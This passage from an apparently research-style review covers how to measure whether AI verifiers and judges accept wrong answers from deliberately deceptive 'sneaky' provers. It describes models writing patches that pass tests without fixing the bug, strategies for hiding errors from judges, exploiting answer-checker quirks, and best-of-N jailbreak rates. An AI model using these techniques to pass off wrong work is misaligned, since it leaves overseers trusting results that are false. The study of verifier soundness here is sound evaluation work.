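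Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a score used to decide whether to withhold a model's answer to a question about a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. Fixed rules caught every error of the four kinds they covered, and checks that used a language-model judge led the score to withhold 70–90% of the others. But the score withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers before the researchers planted errors in them, so it barely distinguished the model's own mistakes from correct answers. The planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks, which probably made the errors easier to catch.

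### Instructing a model to be wrong

Prompting a model to defend a wrong answer requires no training and no access to the verifier. In the stress tests by Zhang and colleagues, the verifier accepted 6.1% of the answers from a prover given a plain instruction to do this and 9.1% from one told to argue strategically. The difference could be due to chance.

An instructed model can tailor its errors to the verifier if it can read it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested this kind of attack on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs a real bug and the repair is accepted if it passes the project's tests. Rajan gave the attacking model the tests and part of the correct fix, and the model proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and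 the correct fix on 6 to 12 inputs, and counted the patch as wrong if their results differed on any input.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, at least one wrong patch was accepted on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompt, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One patch applied certain settings only for the exact file names in the tests. Not all of these errors matter, however. A patch went wrong on an input that the bug report describes in only 8.2% of tasks for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one.

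These rates are per task, so they are not false acceptance rates either. Sonnet 4 wrote 127 patches. The tests accepted 25 of them, and 18 of those were wrong. If all 102 failing patches were wrong too, the tests accepted 18 of 120 wrong patches, or 15%.

The attack cost only $1.43 in model calls for Sonnet 4, but a model told to write a wrong patch sometimes writes a correct one. When Rajan hid the correct fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. The share was 4% when the model could see the fix and avoid it. Counting every passing patch as a false acceptance would therefore overstate the rate. A failed attack is weak evidence that the verifier is sound, since a newer model with the same prompt broke more than twice as many tasks.

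### Human red-teamers

Before models could reliably plant subtle errors, researchers paid people to do it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience inserted bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT. They explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, which gave the researchers an independent record of what was wrong. OpenAI used the results to train and test CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code.

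The contractors could also test each bug on a language-model critic, and the researchers asked them to check that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. This filter is loose, because a critic that catches a certain bug 80% of the time will miss it at least once in three independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

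The inserted bugs were harder for people to find, and more severe on average, than bugs that human raters had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Part of that gap arises because the second group included only bugs that someone had already found. Still, the result is the opposite of the one for database queries, where planted errors were the easier ones. The contractors had tested their bugs against a critic, while the database errors came from a checklist that the checks already covered.

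People can write errors that exploit a reviewer's assumptions, but these differ from the errors models make. In McAleese and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning improved CriticGPT more on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and the model learned to leave out of its critiques the kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Human-written errors are also slow to update. Data collection took several months, and the researchers replaced the contractors' critic only twice in that time. They suggested training models to insert the bugs instead.

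### Choosing the most convincing wrong sample

A tester can let a model attempt each problem many times, discard the correct solutions and submit the wrong one that the verifier scores highest. This requires a known answer to each problem and a score for every sample, but no training or deceptive prompt. Drawing more samples can raise the highest score among the wrong solutions but cannot lower it.

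McAleese and colleagues tried something similar on hard programming problems, sorting the samples with test suites instead of a verifier's scores. With enough sampling, they found failing programs that contractors struggled to tell from passing ones when given 20 minutes and not running the code. Critiques from an early model did not significantly help the contractors. The researchers suspect this was because they used more computing power to find the programs than to critique them, drawing many samples but only one critique of each program.

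Sampling a thousand answers will almost certainly miss a wrong answer that the model produces once in a million attempts, even if the verifier would always accept it. A search can reach such an answer in small steps. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), an attacker proposes 16 changes to a program, keeps the version with the highest verifier score and repeats. Against a fixed learned verifier, the score stopped rising after about 15 steps (about 240 candidates), and the search remained stuck on bad programs. Their true quality was 0.178, compared with 0.869 when the same search ran against a sound verifier.

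### Learning from the verifier's verdicts

Such a search starts again on every problem. In *Learning Strategies to Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) looked for tricks that carry over to new problems. They gave language-model agents sound mathematical proofs and had each agent make 25 attempts to plant an error in one proof. A separate agent checked that the change really broke a step. A judge that had not seen the original then listed every error it could find, and another agent reported back whether the planted error was on the list. A further agent used the records of all these attempts to write a guide of up to 20,000 characters on what had worked and what had not.

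The researchers then tested the guide on other proofs, where no agent received feedback. When GPT-5.6-sol filled all the roles, the judge was 1.5 times as likely to miss errors planted with the guide as errors planted without it. With Claude Opus 5, it was 3.5 times as likely. The guides recommend keeping later steps consistent with the error. They also recommend putting the error in the justification for a step and leaving the conclusion unchanged, because a false conclusion prompts the judge to look for a counterexample.

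In one proof, for example, the original rounds a logarithm up to a whole number. The altered version adds a claim that this rounding is negligible in the limit, meaning that the ratio of the exact expression to the simplified one tends to 1. In some cases the ratio actually tends to 1/√8. The final estimate is still true, but its justification is false, so a tester who checks only the conclusion would count the proof as correct.

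Giving the judge more time to reason helped only partly. For each model, fresh judges at a higher reasoning setting reviewed 12 errors that had previously escaped detection. GPT-5.6-sol missed about half of its set, and Claude Opus 5 missed every error in the reviews that finished. Many errors that got past one model also got past the other. GPT-5.6-sol missed 22 of 40 errors selected for getting past Claude, and Claude missed 10 of 40 selected for getting past GPT-5.6-sol.

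A miss here means the judge did not list the planted error, even if it objected to something else. On graduate course notes, GPT-5.6-sol reported about 17 other errors per review, so it would have rejected many of those proofs anyway. On a set of research manuscripts from OpenAI, most reviews that missed the planted error reported no errors, so those were clear false acceptances. The ground truth also comes largely from a language model of the same kind as the judge. Shabadi and colleagues checked ten of its validity verdicts for each model by hand.

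### Self-Play Critic

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic) pits a sneaky generator, which rewrites correct steps to make them wrong, against a critic that judges whether the rewritten step is correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built both from copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained the generator on 13,000 examples of such rewrites, and the critic on about 21,800 short critiques that agreed with human labels.

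A third model, the solver, supplies solutions with correct answers. The researchers pick a step at random, and the generator chooses one of five error types: a faulty inference, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. It then rewrites the step to include that error. To check whether the new step is wrong, the researchers have the solver complete the solution several times from each version of the step. The alteration counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

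In the paint problem, the generator might change 1,150 divided by 400 from 2.875 to 3.25. If the solver always continues to $100, the change counts as an error. If the solver corrects the mistake even once and reaches $75, the researchers discard the change. This rule avoids human labelling, but it measures a step's effect on one solver, which is not quite the same as the step's correctness. A valid but distracting step that always leads the solver to a wrong answer would count as an error.

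The critic sees only alterations that pass this test. If it detects the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. The generator also gets −1 for an alteration that fails the test. Its training data contained equal numbers of failed alterations, errors the critic caught and errors the critic missed. When the researchers left out the failed alterations, the trained generator derailed the solver in only 12.1% of attempts, down from 21.5% before any self-play, and was no better at fooling the critic.

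The generator started out weaker than the critic, which missed only 20.6% of the generator's errors. After both were trained for one round, the new critic missed 13.2% of the new generator's errors. Training on these one-sided games lowered the critic's score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled solution steps, from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers therefore paired the new generator with the original critic, which missed 32.5% of the generator's errors. They then retrained the original critic on data from both rounds, and it scored 77.7%, compared with 70.8% before self-play.

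The ProcessBench score covers equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, so it does not show how often the critic accepts wrong ones. Two other benchmarks score correct and wrong steps separately. On PRM800K, the false acceptance rate fell slightly over the two rounds, from 25.8% to 23.1%. On DeltaBench, which has longer solutions from reasoning models, it rose from 36.0% to 47.2%. The critic's average score on DeltaBench still improved, because the share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%.

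The generator also improved. After two rounds, it caused the solver to make an error in 33.6% of attempts, and the original critic missed 30.3% of those errors. About 10% of all attempts succeeded against both the solver and the original critic, up from about 4% at the start. The researchers report the generators' success only against the original critic and the first-round critic, so the final critic's false acceptance rate under attack is unknown.

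In later, related designs, models corrupt other things. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model removes code from a software project, then deletes or weakens the tests that would expose the damage, to create training problems for a bug-fixing model. The attacker in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) corrupts part of a correct chain of reasoning, and its training depends on whether the solver still reaches the right answer. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a frozen detector's scores to train a generator of false statements, in a field that has no ready-made way to check truth automatically.

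### False objections to correct work

A critic can also invent mistakes in correct solutions. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* uses this approach in its Critic-Discernment Game. The misleading critic sees only correct solutions and earns a reward when the prover switches to a wrong answer, while a helpful critic sees only wrong solutions. The prover earns a reward for ending with the correct answer and a bonus if its first answer was correct.

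To train the misleading critic, the researchers sample several of the prover's replies to each false objection and keep the objection only if it misled the prover more than 75% of the time. The prover also adapts, and its success rate in resisting a lightly trained misleading critic rose from 24.0% to 56.3%.

A tester could use such a critic to measure how far a verifier's true acceptance rate falls when someone raises false objections, but not to measure false acceptance. When the researchers removed the helpful critic and trained the prover against false objections alone, it became worse at reviewing its own work on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Before training, reviewing its answers raised its accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. After training with only the misleading critic, reviewing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, whereas after training with both critics it raised accuracy by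 1.4 points. The researchers suggest that a prover that meets only misleading critics may learn to ignore all criticism.

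## Why must the right answers be known independently?

A sneaky prover sometimes gives a right answer by accident. Kirchner and colleagues counted two of their attacks as successful only once 95% of the prover's answers were wrong, which still allows one right answer in twenty. To calculate a false acceptance rate, a tester has to separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and neither the prover's role nor the verifier's verdict is enough to do that.

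### Role labels and correctness labels

Suppose a prover in the sneaky role writes 1,000 solutions, and the tester knows the right answers.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 85 | 765 | 850 |
| Accidentally right | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| All | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

The sneaky role gave 1,000 answers, of which 850 were wrong. The verifier accepted 85 of the wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate was 10%. It also accepted 140 of the 150 correct answers. A tester who treated every answer from the sneaky role as wrong would count those 140 as false acceptances too, and would report a rate of 225 out of 1,000, or 22.5%.

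The count by role mixes the false acceptance rate with the true acceptance rate, in proportion to how often the prover is wrong:

0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 93.3% = 22.5%.

The count by role can therefore change when the verifier does not. If more training makes the prover wrong 99% of the time and both of the verifier's rates stay the same, the count by role falls to 10.8%, and the verifier would seem twice as hard to fool. The distortion is relatively larger for a good verifier. With a false acceptance rate of 1% and a true acceptance rate of 93%, a prover that is wrong 95% of the time produces a count by role of 5.6%.

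Roles also mislead in the other direction, because a helpful prover makes mistakes, and accepting one of them is a false acceptance.

Using the verifier's own verdict as the label would make the false acceptance rate zero by definition, since every accepted answer would count as right. Using a similar model's verdict creates a similar problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own tests of code-quality judges. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 test cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so for most cases a judge's agreement with the "ground truth" was agreement with another model.

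### A few wrong labels can swamp a low rate

Answer keys contain errors too. Suppose a tester has 1,000 outputs labelled wrong, but 30 of them are right. The verifier correctly accepts 27 of those 30 and wrongly accepts about 10 of the other 970. The measured false acceptance rate is 37 out of 1,000, or 3.7%, while the true rate is about 1%.

If e is the share of outputs labelled wrong that are in fact right, then

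measured rate = (1 − e) × false acceptance rate + e × true acceptance rate.

If e is 3% and the true acceptance rate is 90%, even a perfectly sound verifier would have a measured rate of 2.7%. The tester can solve the equation for the true rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, but the result depends heavily on e. For the same measured rate of 3.7%, the true rate would be 1.9% if e were 2%, and 0.1% if e were 4%.

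Label errors of this size are common. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% of them were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checking program had not recognised an equivalent answer. With these labels, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer and accepts 90% of correct ones would have a measured false acceptance rate of 14.8%. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct.

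Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key may be wrong for some of their ChatGPT-generated problems. They compared verifiers trained on the generated problems with verifiers trained on the original ones and saw no significant difference in accuracy. This suggests that any wrong labels did little harm to training, but the comparison could easily miss an error rate of a few percent in the labels.

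The opposite error, labelling a wrong answer as right, hides false acceptances. One answer checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey passed answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. If a tester used that checker to label outputs, those wrong answers would count as right, and accepting them would not raise the verifier's measured false acceptance rate.

### Why mislabelled problems attract the prover

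Label errors do more damage when the prover trains on them. A sneaky prover earns a reward only when the verifier accepts an answer labelled wrong, even if that answer is actually correct. On a mislabelled problem, giving the correct answer is often the easiest way to earn this reward.

Suppose the answer key for the paint problem mistakenly says $100 instead of $75. Of the four solutions in the section on training, solution B, which is clear and correct, had the highest verifier score, 1.3. With the faulty key, B counts as wrong, so it earns the sneaky prover 1.3 under the correctness-gated reward, the most of the four. Solution A, which wrongly reaches $100, counts as right and gets the penalty of −2. Training on this problem therefore teaches the sneaky prover to solve it correctly.

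Right answers mislabelled as wrong become a bigger problem as the verifier improves. A better verifier accepts fewer wrong answers but still accepts the mislabelled right ones, so they make up a growing share of the prover's apparent successes. In the example with 30 wrong labels, mislabelled answers account for 27 of the 37 acceptances. Choosing the most convincing of many "wrong" samples has the same effect, since a correct solution is likely to be one of the most convincing.

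A prover might even learn a trick that works on every problem. If the program that compares answers treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, the prover can solve each problem correctly and write the answer in a form the program marks wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the key. Models can learn to exploit such quirks in ordinary training. In one experiment, a model started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

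Selecting test questions can concentrate label errors even when no model is trained. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five datasets of correct and flawed solutions, with experts' notes on the errors. For the medical set, they chose 319 exam questions so that GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key on 80% of them. Two clinicians then answered each question without seeing the key, and on 97 questions (about 30%) neither chose the key's answer. Those questions may have been hard, the key may have been wrong, or the mostly British-trained clinicians may have followed different practice from the American exam. But choosing questions on which a capable model disagrees with the key will tend to select questions whose key is wrong, much as the sneaky reward does. Recchia and colleagues left the 97 questions out of their main results.

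A tester can remove much of the distortion by rechecking only the outputs that count as false acceptances. In the example, that means reading 37 solutions instead of 1,000, and removing the 27 correct ones brings the rate down to about 1%. Rechecking can change a result considerably. In an audit of code tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, only about half of the answers flagged as false acceptances turned out to be wrong. But rechecking does not make up for the training in which the prover learned to give right answers. A prover trained with a clean answer key might have found more real weaknesses, so the corrected rate may be too low.

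### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Even with a perfect answer key, an answer checker passes any solution that ends in the right answer, regardless of its reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied such solutions by six open models to competition mathematics problems. Human annotators checked them for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts.

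In one example, a model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. In another, a 70-billion-parameter model listed seven steps it would take, carried out none of them, and then stated the right answer.

Wang and colleagues found faulty solutions of this kind in every model and dataset they examined. These solutions made up a larger share of correct answers on harder problems, and a larger share for general models than for models specialised in mathematics. Drawing more samples did not fix this. The effect was worst when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any sample matched the key, because more attempts give a model more chances to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The study tested models from 2024 and did not include newer ones that reason at length before answering.

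The way a tester labels solutions can substantially change the measured rate. The verifier in the earlier example accepted 931 of 950 correct solutions and 30 of 50 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 60%. Suppose 50 of the 950 reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the verifier accepts 45 of these. A tester who labels all 50 as wrong would count 75 false acceptances among 100 wrong solutions, a rate of 75%.

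Judging the reasoning also requires a rule for what counts as a fault. Wang and colleagues' annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer, so two careful annotators might disagree about whether the paint solution that uses 2.9 instead of 2.875 is faulty.

*FindTheFlaws* shows that right answers with flawed reasoning can be common and hard to detect. In its programming set, GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether a program solved a problem. Annotators found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. In the set based on university-level science and mathematics, 4 of the 95 solutions with a planted error still reached the right answer, so an answer checker would have labelled them correct.

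The published version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which includes results for newer models, tested whether a model could name the fault in a flawed argument. The best model named the same error as a human expert 76.8% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 40.1% of the time when it reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Human experts matched the recorded error 59.6% and 26.4% of the time, respectively. A language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. The low human figures suggest that experts often disagree about what is wrong with an argument whose conclusion is right, so some of the models' apparent misses may also be disagreements.

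A sneaky prover trained on final answers has no reason to produce solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, because they count as right and bring it a penalty or, at best, no reward. The verifier's false acceptance rate against this prover therefore gives little information about whether the verifier checks reasoning. This is a serious gap for proofs and medical justifications, where the reasoning is much of what the reader needs.

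### Using a second model as referee

Without an answer key, the cheapest way to label the outputs is with a second model. This model can score almost anything, including reasoning, but its errors carry over into the measured rate. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how useful a model's labels can be.

A referee's agreement with experts is only weak assurance that its estimates are accurate. If a referee is right about a share r of outputs, its estimate of the share that are correct can still be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. A referee that is right 99% of the time could be off by one percentage point, which is as large as the entire false acceptance rate in the earlier example.

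A referee can also rank verifiers in the wrong order. Suppose it gives the right label 84% of the time. A verifier that makes the same decisions agrees with it 100% of the time, one that is right in all of those cases and in another 10% of cases agrees 90% of the time, and a perfect verifier agrees 84% of the time. Dorner and colleagues proved that such a referee reverses the order of any set of binary classifiers that differ in accuracy, if they are all right wherever it is right. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy on a broad knowledge benchmark, got the ranking of the ten leading models badly wrong.

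A tester can correct the bias with a small set of trusted labels. Suppose the referee marks 80% of 10,000 answers as correct. On 200 answers that experts have also checked, it marks 82% as correct when only 75% are. It overestimates the share of correct answers there by seven points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 73%. This removes the bias on average, but the correction is uncertain because it is based on only 200 expert labels.

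Dorner and colleagues' main theorem limits how many trusted labels such corrections can save. If the referee is no more accurate than the model being evaluated, no unbiased method can cut the number needed by more than half. An estimate of a verifier's accuracy from 1,000 expert labels plus unlimited referee labels would then be no more precise than one from 2,000 expert labels alone. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

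*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimate the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. Those rates depend on who wrote the answers, so rates measured on ordinary outputs may be badly wrong for a sneaky prover's answers.

The most serious problem is that the referee may make the same mistakes as the verifier. In the earlier example, 850 of the 1,000 sneaky outputs are wrong, and the verifier accepts 85 of those. Suppose the referee labels 60 of those 85 as right and labels every other output correctly. Its labels are correct for 94% of the outputs. But it labels only 790 outputs as wrong, and the verifier accepts 25 of them, so the measured false acceptance rate is 3.2% instead of 10%.

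Language models often make the same errors. In the experiments with learned strategies for planting errors, a second model also missed many of the errors that the first one missed. Adding more judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If nine judges each made independent errors on 10% of outputs, their majority would be wrong only about 0.09% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting in that study, although another study had more success.

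A model trained against one judge can also learn to fool another. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts learned to write outputs that also fooled the separate judge used as the gold standard. A tester relying on the second judge would have missed the problem.

### Expert labels

Experts can score both answers and reasoning in any field that has experts, but they are slow. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, even with internet access. At half an hour per opinion, getting two opinions on each of 1,000 outputs would take 1,000 hours.

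Reviewers also disagree. In the surgery set, two reviewers marked every sentence of the model-written arguments, and only one of them saw a problem in 479 of the 2,383 sentences (about 20%). Recchia and colleagues excluded these sentences from the tests, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but may also remove the subtle errors that a sneaky prover would use. In a set of graduate-level science questions, where most validators had a PhD in a relevant field, only 7 of 198 questions had to be removed because the validators disagreed with the question's author.

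What experts know about the source of the outputs may influence their judgments. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the model had been right on only 20% of the questions according to the answer key. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before this and 57.6% afterwards. The others, who divided the second opinions among themselves, showed no significant change. When experts label a sneaky prover's outputs, it would help to mix in solutions from a helpful prover and not say which is which.

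### Formal proofs and execution tests

Where it applies, a formal proof checker such as Lean is the strongest substitute for independently known answers. It checks the reasoning as well as the conclusion, but only for the formal statement it is given, so someone still has to make sure that statement is the intended one. An audit of five formal benchmarks, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. A system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it certified were wrong.

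A program that fails a valid execution test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still be wrong on other inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found wrong programs passing two popular sets of tests, at a rate strongly correlated with the accuracy of the model that wrote them. If a tester uses such tests as ground truth for a verifier that reads code, the wrong programs that pass will count as correct. Their errors are often subtle, so the measured false acceptance rate leaves out some of the errors most likely to fool the verifier.

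More tests reduce this problem if the tests are correct. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. But in another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the repaired tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution. Such tests label correct programs as wrong, which inflates the measured false acceptance rate of a verifier that rightly accepts them.

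### Flaws that the tester planted

A tester who plants an error knows what and where it is, without needing an expert to judge every output. The tester can also score whether the verifier found the actual flaw or rejected the solution for a bad reason.

Recchia and colleagues ran the altered programs on the benchmark's original tests to confirm that each change broke the program. Self-Play Critic instead infers an error when a solver no longer reaches the right answer. People reviewed every planted flaw in the science and mathematics set and revised the ones that did not work.

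A tester can plant flaws in solutions to measure how well a verifier detects them, and may find that the verifier is weak. But planting flaws does not provide labels for the solutions that a trained sneaky prover writes from scratch, so the tester needs another source of labels to measure how the verifier does against that prover. Recchia and colleagues also caution that planted errors may differ from those of deceptive models.

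### Where labels are scarce

Soundness is easiest to measure on problems where oversight is least needed. If a problem has a reliable answer key, people can usually check the answer against it without a verifier that reads the solution. They need such a verifier most for questions without a key, where its false acceptances are hard to count. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where any ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect.

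They reply that a verifier that becomes hard to fool on labelled problems might also be hard to fool on unlabelled ones, especially if its training covers many different fields. This is plausible if the verifier has learned general skills such as following an argument and checking each step. However, Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one dataset and did not test whether the results carry over.

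Evidence from other work suggests that the rates themselves do not carry over well from one field to another. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the same weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of items in medicine and 19.8% in science, measured against a panel of stronger models. The 2026 results for *FindTheFlaws* also vary by field. The best model had an F1 score of 0.981 out of 1 at telling correct programs from flawed ones, but only 0.799 on graduate-level science. F1 combines how many correct solutions the model recognises with how often it is right when it calls one correct. The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-4o and o3-mini did very poorly at explaining errors in legal arguments, where Claude models did well, although the legal set had only ten questions. None of these tests used a trained sneaky prover, so they do not show whether resistance to attack carries over any better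 than ordinary skill.

Researchers can make the labelled case more like the unlabelled one by choosing a verifier that doesn't know enough to answer the questions itself. In this approach, called sandwiching, the prover knows more than the verifier but less than the experts who supply the labels. Researchers can then count false acceptances when the verifier depends on the prover's explanation.

Sandwiching works only while experts outperform the prover, and in some fields they no longer do. On the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, the best model scored 0.937 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, while a single clinician scored 0.548. The labels came from questions on which at least one of the two clinicians had agreed with the exam's answer key. As provers improve, reliable labels will increasingly require several experts, more time per question, or problems whose answers can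 be checked in other ways.

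## How is false acceptance under attack turned into a number?

Even with independent labels, a tester has to decide which answers to count, how many attempts the sneaky prover gets, and how to treat its accidentally correct answers. These decisions can make the same verifier's measured false acceptance rate several times higher or lower.

### A measurement from start to finish

The tester first freezes the verifier, including its prompt, sampling settings and threshold. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often language-model judges accept known tricks, such as answering with a single bracket, and then trained a small model against the same judges. They kept each judge's prompt and settings identical in both stages so that the measured rates would also apply during training. The tester should choose the threshold using solutions outside the test set, to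 avoid the temptation to pick whichever threshold makes the verifier look good.

The verifier's training, the sneaky prover's training and the test each use a separate set of problems. During training, a prover can memorise a wrong solution that the verifier happened to accept, so its success on that problem is weak evidence that it would succeed on new ones. A prompted attacker also needs fresh test problems if someone revised the prompt after seeing where it worked. Lyu and colleagues held back 100 problems from each of their two training pools for evaluation, and kept both pools free of the 471 problems they had used to test the judges.

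The tester then trains or prompts the sneaky prover within a fixed attack budget and has it attempt the test problems. Only its wrong answers count towards the false acceptance rate. A helpful prover attempts the same problems, and the tester computes the true acceptance rate from its correct solutions.

Some outputs will be unreadable, so the tester needs to decide in advance how to count them. In their two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues counted four runs as rejections because the software could not parse the prover's replies. Three of these runs came from the prover given the plain instruction to deceive. Excluding them would have raised the false acceptance rate for that prover only from 12 in 198 to 12 in 195, but the choice could matter with a prover that gave unreadable replies more often.

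Other results from Zhang and colleagues show why the false acceptance rate should be reported with the true acceptance rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, one verifier accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32.1%) but only 24 of 96 correct ones (25.0%). Its acceptance was therefore no evidence that an answer was right, which the false acceptance rate alone would not have shown. The wrong answers here were natural errors, but a rate measured under attack needs the same comparison.

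### Moving the threshold

Suppose a tester has 200 problems and a verifier, A, that scores solutions from 0 to 1. For each problem, the sneaky prover writes solutions until it has five wrong ones, and the helpful prover writes solutions until it has five correct ones. The verifier then scores these 2,000 solutions.

| Threshold | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
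| 0.50 | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| 0.70 | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| 0.75 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 halves the false acceptance rate and lowers the true acceptance rate by seven percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the proportion of solutions that are correct. If 950 of 1,000 solutions are correct, the higher threshold would block about three more wrong solutions and about 67 more correct ones.

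A false acceptance rate at one fixed threshold describes a verifier as someone will use it, but it is a poor way to compare two verifiers, because their true acceptance rates may differ. Suppose a second verifier, B, accepts 85% of correct solutions and 8% of the wrong solutions from its own attacker. At a threshold of 0.75, A also accepts 85% of correct solutions, but only 5% of wrong ones. A is therefore better at the same true acceptance rate, even though B looks sounder than A does at a threshold of 0.50.

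The order could reverse at a different true acceptance rate, so it is better to report both rates at many thresholds. The strict thresholds matter especially when people use a verifier to choose among many attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical analysis in which the verifier's behaviour near zero false acceptance limits the accuracy anyone can reach with it, and in which measurements made with little computing power do not predict that limit. A verifier that only answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but a tester can ask it several times and vary the number of yeses required.

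Reusing one set of wrong solutions at every threshold can underestimate false acceptance at the higher thresholds. A prover trained to get past a threshold of 0.50 may write many solutions that score 0.55. Raising the threshold to 0.70 rejects all of them, but a prover retrained against 0.70 might learn to get past that too. To avoid this problem, the tester can train a new prover for each threshold or, as Kirchner and colleagues did, reward the prover for higher scores without any threshold.

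### Allowing several attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so the tester can measure the share of problems on which the verifier accepts at least one of k wrong attempts. At a threshold of 0.50, verifier A accepted 120 wrong solutions. If these fell on 50 of the 200 problems, the false acceptance rate for a single attempt is still 12%, but the verifier accepted at least one of five wrong attempts on 25% of the problems.

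The 25% is also the verifier's false acceptance rate against an attacker that writes five wrong solutions, sees the verifier's scores and submits the highest-scoring one. That solution passes exactly when at least one of the five would have passed.

If problem i has probability pᵢ that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected rate for k attempts is the average over problems of

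1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

The average probability of accepting a wrong answer is not enough to work out how often the verifier accepts at least one of several attempts, just as it is not enough for repeated readings of one answer. With an average of 12%, the rate for five attempts is 47% if all problems are alike, but only 12% if the verifier always accepts wrong answers on some problems and never on the rest.

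In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found published comparisons that mix the two kinds of rate. Their examples are attacks that get chat models to comply with harmful requests. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which drew 392 responses to each request, and 31% for an older method, which drew one. With 392 responses, a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

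They also found that the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, affects the two rates differently. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Two testers using the same attacker and verifier at different temperatures could therefore get similar rates for one attempt but very different rates for 49.

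The ranking of attackers can change with the number of attempts they get at each problem. Suppose one attacker always succeeds on 20% of problems and never on the others, while another has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at any problem. The first is ahead with one or two attempts, but the second reaches 27% with three attempts and 79% with fifteen. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal between two real attacks on a chat model, where the attack that was weaker on one attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

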